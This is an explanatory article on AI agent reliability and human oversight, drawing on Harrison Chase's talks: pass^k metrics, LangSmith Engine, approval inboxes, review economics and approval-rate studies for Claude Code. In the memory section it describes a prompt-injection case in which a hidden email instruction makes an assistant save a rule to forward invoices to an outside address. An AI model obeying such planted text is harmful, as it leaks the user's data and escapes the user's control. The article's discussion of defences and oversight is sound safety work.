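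The benchmark also measures how often an agent succeeds on all *k* tries at the same task. If each try is independent and has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them succeed is *p* to the power of *k*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of succeeding on all eight of eight tries, while one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 92% chance.

Two agents with the same average can therefore be very different to work with. Suppose one always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while the other has an even chance on every task. Both average 50%. If a task counts only when the agent solves it on all eight tries, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 0.4%. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but couldn't rely on the second for any of them.

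Fanelli said the best average score on tau-bench at the time was about 48%, by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The 12.5% that Huang had cited to Chase a few months earlier was the share of problems reported on GitHub that SWE-agent, a coding agent from Princeton, had solved. A simpler system that only retrieved relevant material had solved 3.8%. Chase replied that SWE-agent had to work on many different projects, and that a specialised product such as Vercel's v0, which generates web pages, was probably much more reliable. He also mentioned Elastic's agents, which were good enough to release, but he had no reliability figures for them.

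Both scores are now out of date, as by 2026 researchers were comparing coding agents on harder tests, such as the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks used by Li and colleagues. But Chase's reply shows why he now wants companies to have their own benchmarks. A general score revealed little about Elastic's agents, and their release didn't show how often they failed.

### An agent that looks for other agents' mistakes

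A busy agent can produce millions of traces, far more than anyone can read. LangSmith Engine, which LangChain launched in May 2026, is meant to do much of that reading. It looks for errors, low scores from model judges, unhappy users and odd patterns such as a sudden rise in the number of steps. It then groups similar failures into a single issue.

In *Introducing LangSmith Engine*, Tannyhill (2026) gives the example of a support agent that tries to cancel subscriptions when customers are only asking about their options. Engine collects the relevant traces and finds an ambiguous description of the cancellation tool in the agent's code. It drafts a clearer description for a developer to approve, proposes a judge to watch for the same mistake, and adds the failed conversations to the test set.

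Saltzgaber and Tannyhill (2026) report in *New in LangSmith Engine* that Engine had scanned more than 60 million traces by late August and found over 20,000 issues, or about one for every 3,000 traces. Its score on IssueBench, LangChain's private benchmark for finding and grouping issues, had more than doubled since May. They don't give the scores, so Engine could have improved from 10% to over 20% or from 40% to over 80%. They also don't report how many issues were false alarms or how many real ones Engine missed. Engine did not yet run its proposed fixes against a customer's test set, though LangChain planned to add this.

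At Sequoia's event, Chase said Engine was very good at finding small, specific errors, but it "doesn't find the bigger directional things about the agent". Customers wanted more help spotting whole areas where people asked for things the agent wasn't built to do. Tannyhill had listed such requests among the signals Engine looks for, so noticing one is apparently easier than working out what a large number of them mean. Chase wasn't sure how much of this LangChain could automate, because the fix might be a new source of data, which Engine can't supply by rewriting a prompt.

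## When does Chase think a person should step in?

Chase wants people to check an agent's work at a few important points and otherwise leave it alone. He told Sequoia Capital's hosts in June 2024 that a copilot, an assistant that works with a person one message at a time, can do only as much as that person has time to supervise. An agent working alone can do far more, he said, but is also more likely to go wrong.

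Chase thought chat had caught on because people can watch an answer appear and correct it immediately. But chat keeps the person involved throughout, so he described designs that would let people step away. Users would need a full log of what the agent had done. They should also be able to rewind to the step where it went wrong, as users of the coding agent Devin could, and give new instructions or change the decision by hand. An inbox could collect requests for help from, say, ten agents running in the background. For written work, an agent could produce a draft and then respond to a batch of comments. It could also address one comment while the person was writing the next, as colleagues do in Google Docs, though Chase thought this would be complicated to build.

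He also wanted agents to learn from these corrections, because nobody wants to give the same feedback 100 times. He said developers still had to work out how to do most of this.

### Ambient agents

At Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent in 2025, Chase described ambient agents, which respond to events rather than to a user's messages, so thousands can run at once. Nobody is waiting for a quick reply, so each agent has time to plan, use many tools and check its results.

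He stressed that "ambient does not mean fully autonomous", and listed four ways for a person to intervene:

- Approve or reject an action. If an agent gives refunds to customers, the company will want someone to approve them, at least at first.
- Edit an action. The person might correct the amount of a refund before the agent issues it.
- Answer a question when the agent gets stuck partway through a job.
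- Return to an earlier step. If the agent made a mistake at step 10 of 100, the person can correct it and have the agent continue from there. Chase calls this "time travel".

All four depend on saved state. When an agent built on LangGraph stops for a person, the software saves everything the agent needs to resume. The person can reply a second or a day later, and the agent continues from the same point. The software also keeps earlier states and loads one of them to go back.

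Returning an agent to an earlier step doesn't undo what it has already done in the world. If it sent an email at step 12, going back to step 10 won't unsend it. Actions that can't be undone need a person's approval beforehand.

Chase gave three reasons for involving people. It improves the results, as when a deep research assistant asks what the user wants before spending a long time on a report. It builds trust, especially if the agent makes payments. It also gives the agent corrections to learn from.

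### The email agent

Chase tested these ideas on his own email. When a message arrives, his agent drafts a reply or a calendar invitation and puts the draft in what he calls an agent inbox, where he can see what the agent proposes to do. The write-up of his 2025 talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair lists the four responses the inbox software offers: accept, edit, respond and ignore.

The first version had no live chat. The agent would notify Chase, he would answer, and then he had to wait for it to notify him again. This was annoying when he only wanted a small change to a reply, so LangChain made the inbox open into a chat. Chase told Sequoia Capital's hosts that this was "a big unlock", and that he didn't think agents could yet rely only on occasional messages. He thought people needed to leave an agent to work and then talk to it directly when it came back with something.

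He also found out how much his email agent had learned from him when he tried to move it to Agent Builder, LangChain's product for making agents without writing code. The new version had the same starting prompt and tools but none of the old one's memory, and he said it "kind of sucks" by comparison. By January he still hadn't fully switched.

Chase took this as a sign that memory could be a "moat" that keeps customers from leaving for a rival. But Agent Builder stores memory in ordinary text files, which he promotes as easy to move to other harnesses, including Claude Code. If moving them works well, memory will do less to keep customers.

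### Why he favours first drafts

At the World's Fair, as Chase explained in *3 ingredients for building reliable enterprise agents* (2025), he used a simple formula to describe when an agent is worth using. If *p* is its chance of success, *V* the value of a success, *L* the loss from a failure and *C* the cost of running it, a company should use the agent only if

*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *C*.

A developer can therefore make an agent worthwhile even if it makes mistakes, by reducing the damage they cause. Chase recommended making changes easy to reverse and having a person approve them. Programmers already do both. A coding agent can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it joins the main program, and the team can restore an earlier version if the reviewer misses a mistake.

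Chase warned against putting a person at every step, because an agent that does only one small step at a time isn't much help. If the agent produces a first draft instead, it can do a lot of work before anyone has to look at it. By January 2026 he was calling first drafts the "killer applications" of long-running agents, since agents could do a lot but still weren't reliable enough to go unchecked.

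Chase's main example was coding, where the draft is the pull request. In incident response, an agent searches a company's logs for the cause of a failure and gives its findings to an engineer. For customer support, he described a system at Klarna, the payments company, in which a simple agent answers first. If it can't solve the problem, a long-running agent investigates in the background and writes a report for the human who takes over.

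The formula also shows that a reviewer helps only if they catch enough mistakes. Suppose an agent handles 95% of refund requests correctly, each success is worth $4 to the company and each mistake costs $100. Leaving aside the cost of running the agent, the company loses an average of $1.20 per request. If it pays a reviewer $1 per request and the reviewer stops 80% of the mistakes, it gains $1.80 per request. If the reviewer stops only 10% of them, it loses $1.70, more than it would lose without a reviewer.

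Chase also thought that review changes people's opinion of an agent. He thought large companies had an "outsized perception" of what could go wrong, and that human approval changed "the cost calculations in people's minds". One LangSmith customer showed its agent's traces to an internal review panel, and the meeting finished early. Traces can help a panel judge an agent, but we can't tell from the early finish whether this panel judged it well.

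### Agents that edit their own instructions

Agent Builder uses corrections to change an agent's future behaviour. In *How we built Agent Builder's memory system* (2026), Chase gives the example of an agent whose only instruction is to summarise meeting notes. When the user asks for bullet points instead of paragraphs, the agent adds that preference to its instruction file and follows it the next time. After three months of corrections, the file might cover several kinds of meeting and the people who usually attend.

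The agents were better at adding rules than at generalising from them. Chase's email assistant began listing every vendor whose sales emails it should ignore, when it needed only one rule to ignore all sales emails. He sometimes had to tell it to tidy its memory.

By default, a person must approve every change to an agent's memory. The main reason is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An email might tell an assistant to forward all invoices to an outside address. If the assistant saves that as a rule, it could keep forwarding invoices long after the email arrived. Users who are less worried can turn approval off, in what LangChain calls "yolo mode".

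Keeping memory in files at least lets people read what the agent has saved. The notes for AI Hot Takes, another podcast Chase appeared on, list auditability as a topic in his comparison of external memory with memory stored in a model's weights.

In the January interview, Huang said that agents repairing themselves from their own traces sounded like "real recursive self improvement". Chase replied that a person was still in the loop. The agent drafts a change to its prompt, and someone reviews it to keep the agent "on the rails". LangChain also wanted to add a process that would read the day's traces each night and update the agent's instructions. Chase believed models could already learn from traces and change their own code, but he saw it as an open question how to do that in a way that is "safe and acceptable to users".

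### OpenClaw and sandboxes

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers, became very popular in early 2026. That March, Chase told VentureBeat that it succeeded because of a willingness to "let it rip" that no major AI company would match. He also doubted that OpenAI's acquisition of OpenClaw would bring the company closer to a safe version for businesses.

Chase would not allow OpenClaw on his own company's laptops. LangChain told its employees not to install it because of a "massive security risk", according to VentureBeat's notes for the episode. The month before, *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) had reported security experts' warnings about the program. Other companies had made similar rules. Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, quoting Wired, reports that a Meta executive told his team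 to keep OpenClaw off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

Chase expected sandboxes for running code to become much more important. If an agent runs a bad command in a sandbox, it can damage only what is inside. In January he had said he was about 90% convinced that agents should be able to write and run code, though he thought models weren't yet good enough at using web browsers.

But a sandbox can't make actions harmless when the agent's job is to email real people or refund real money. Such an agent still needs limits on what it may do or a person to approve its actions.

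Most of the harms Chase describes in these talks fall on the people and companies that use agents. These harms include wrong answers, mistaken payments, damage to a brand, products given away for free, and security breaches.

### Do people read what they approve?

People may not pay close attention to every approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, and warns that reviewing them can become habitual.

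A careful user might also approve 97% of the requests, since most were probably for safe, routine commands. The figure doesn't show whether the rejected 3% included the dangerous ones. Researchers could find out by planting harmful commands among the ordinary ones and counting how many users reject them.

*Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026) reports that people were more selective about larger decisions, rejecting 3% of single commands but a higher share of plans with several steps. This fits Chase's advice to involve people at important points. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they have found a mistake.

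An earlier Anthropic study, published in February 2026, looked at how supervision changes with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* says that it examined millions of interactions in Claude Code and through Anthropic's public API, the service that developers use to build on its models. jc-aiwiki, an online wiki, summarises the figures for Claude Code:

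| Measure | Earlier or newer users | Later or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 or more sessions) |
| Rate at which users interrupted the agent | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Longest runs (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (October 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |

So experienced users more often let the agent work without asking, but they also stopped it more often. They may have watched the work as a whole and stepped in when they saw a problem. An agent with more freedom may also have given them more reasons to stop it.

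Part of the rise in automatic approval may just reflect users changing the settings to suit themselves. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code then asked for approval of each action by default. Long runs were also still unusual, as the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

By August, Anthropic had made automatic approval the default on several of its plans, and said it matched or beat manual review on every measure the company tested. Among business customers, people who used automatic approval submitted about 25% more pull requests. They may already have been more productive, and Anthropic benefits when customers use Claude Code more. The extra pull requests also give reviewers more to read.

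### Can anyone supervise thousands of agents?

Reviewing every draft would soon take up the time that agents are supposed to save. If 1,000 agents each produce one draft a day and each draft takes three minutes to check, checking them all takes 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour workdays. If only one draft in 20 needs attention, checking takes two and a half hours.

The difficulty is choosing the right one in 20. A developer can set a fixed rule, such as requiring a person to approve every refund over $50, and the software will enforce it every time. An agent that asks for help when it is stuck can cover situations the developer didn't foresee, but only if the model detects that it needs help. There is some evidence that agents do ask. AI Agent Economy's *Claude Code Auto Mode* reports that Anthropic found Claude Code stopped for clarification twice as often as people interrupted it. But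 asking doesn't catch the mistakes an agent makes confidently, as LangChain's coding agent did when it reread its own faulty code and decided it looked fine.

The Claude Code figures also come largely from people who had started a task themselves and could watch it. An ambient agent may start when nobody is watching, so its user depends much more on the inbox and the log. Even with coding agents, Chase doesn't check everything. He said in January that he "sometimes" opens the code after Claude Code finishes a job.
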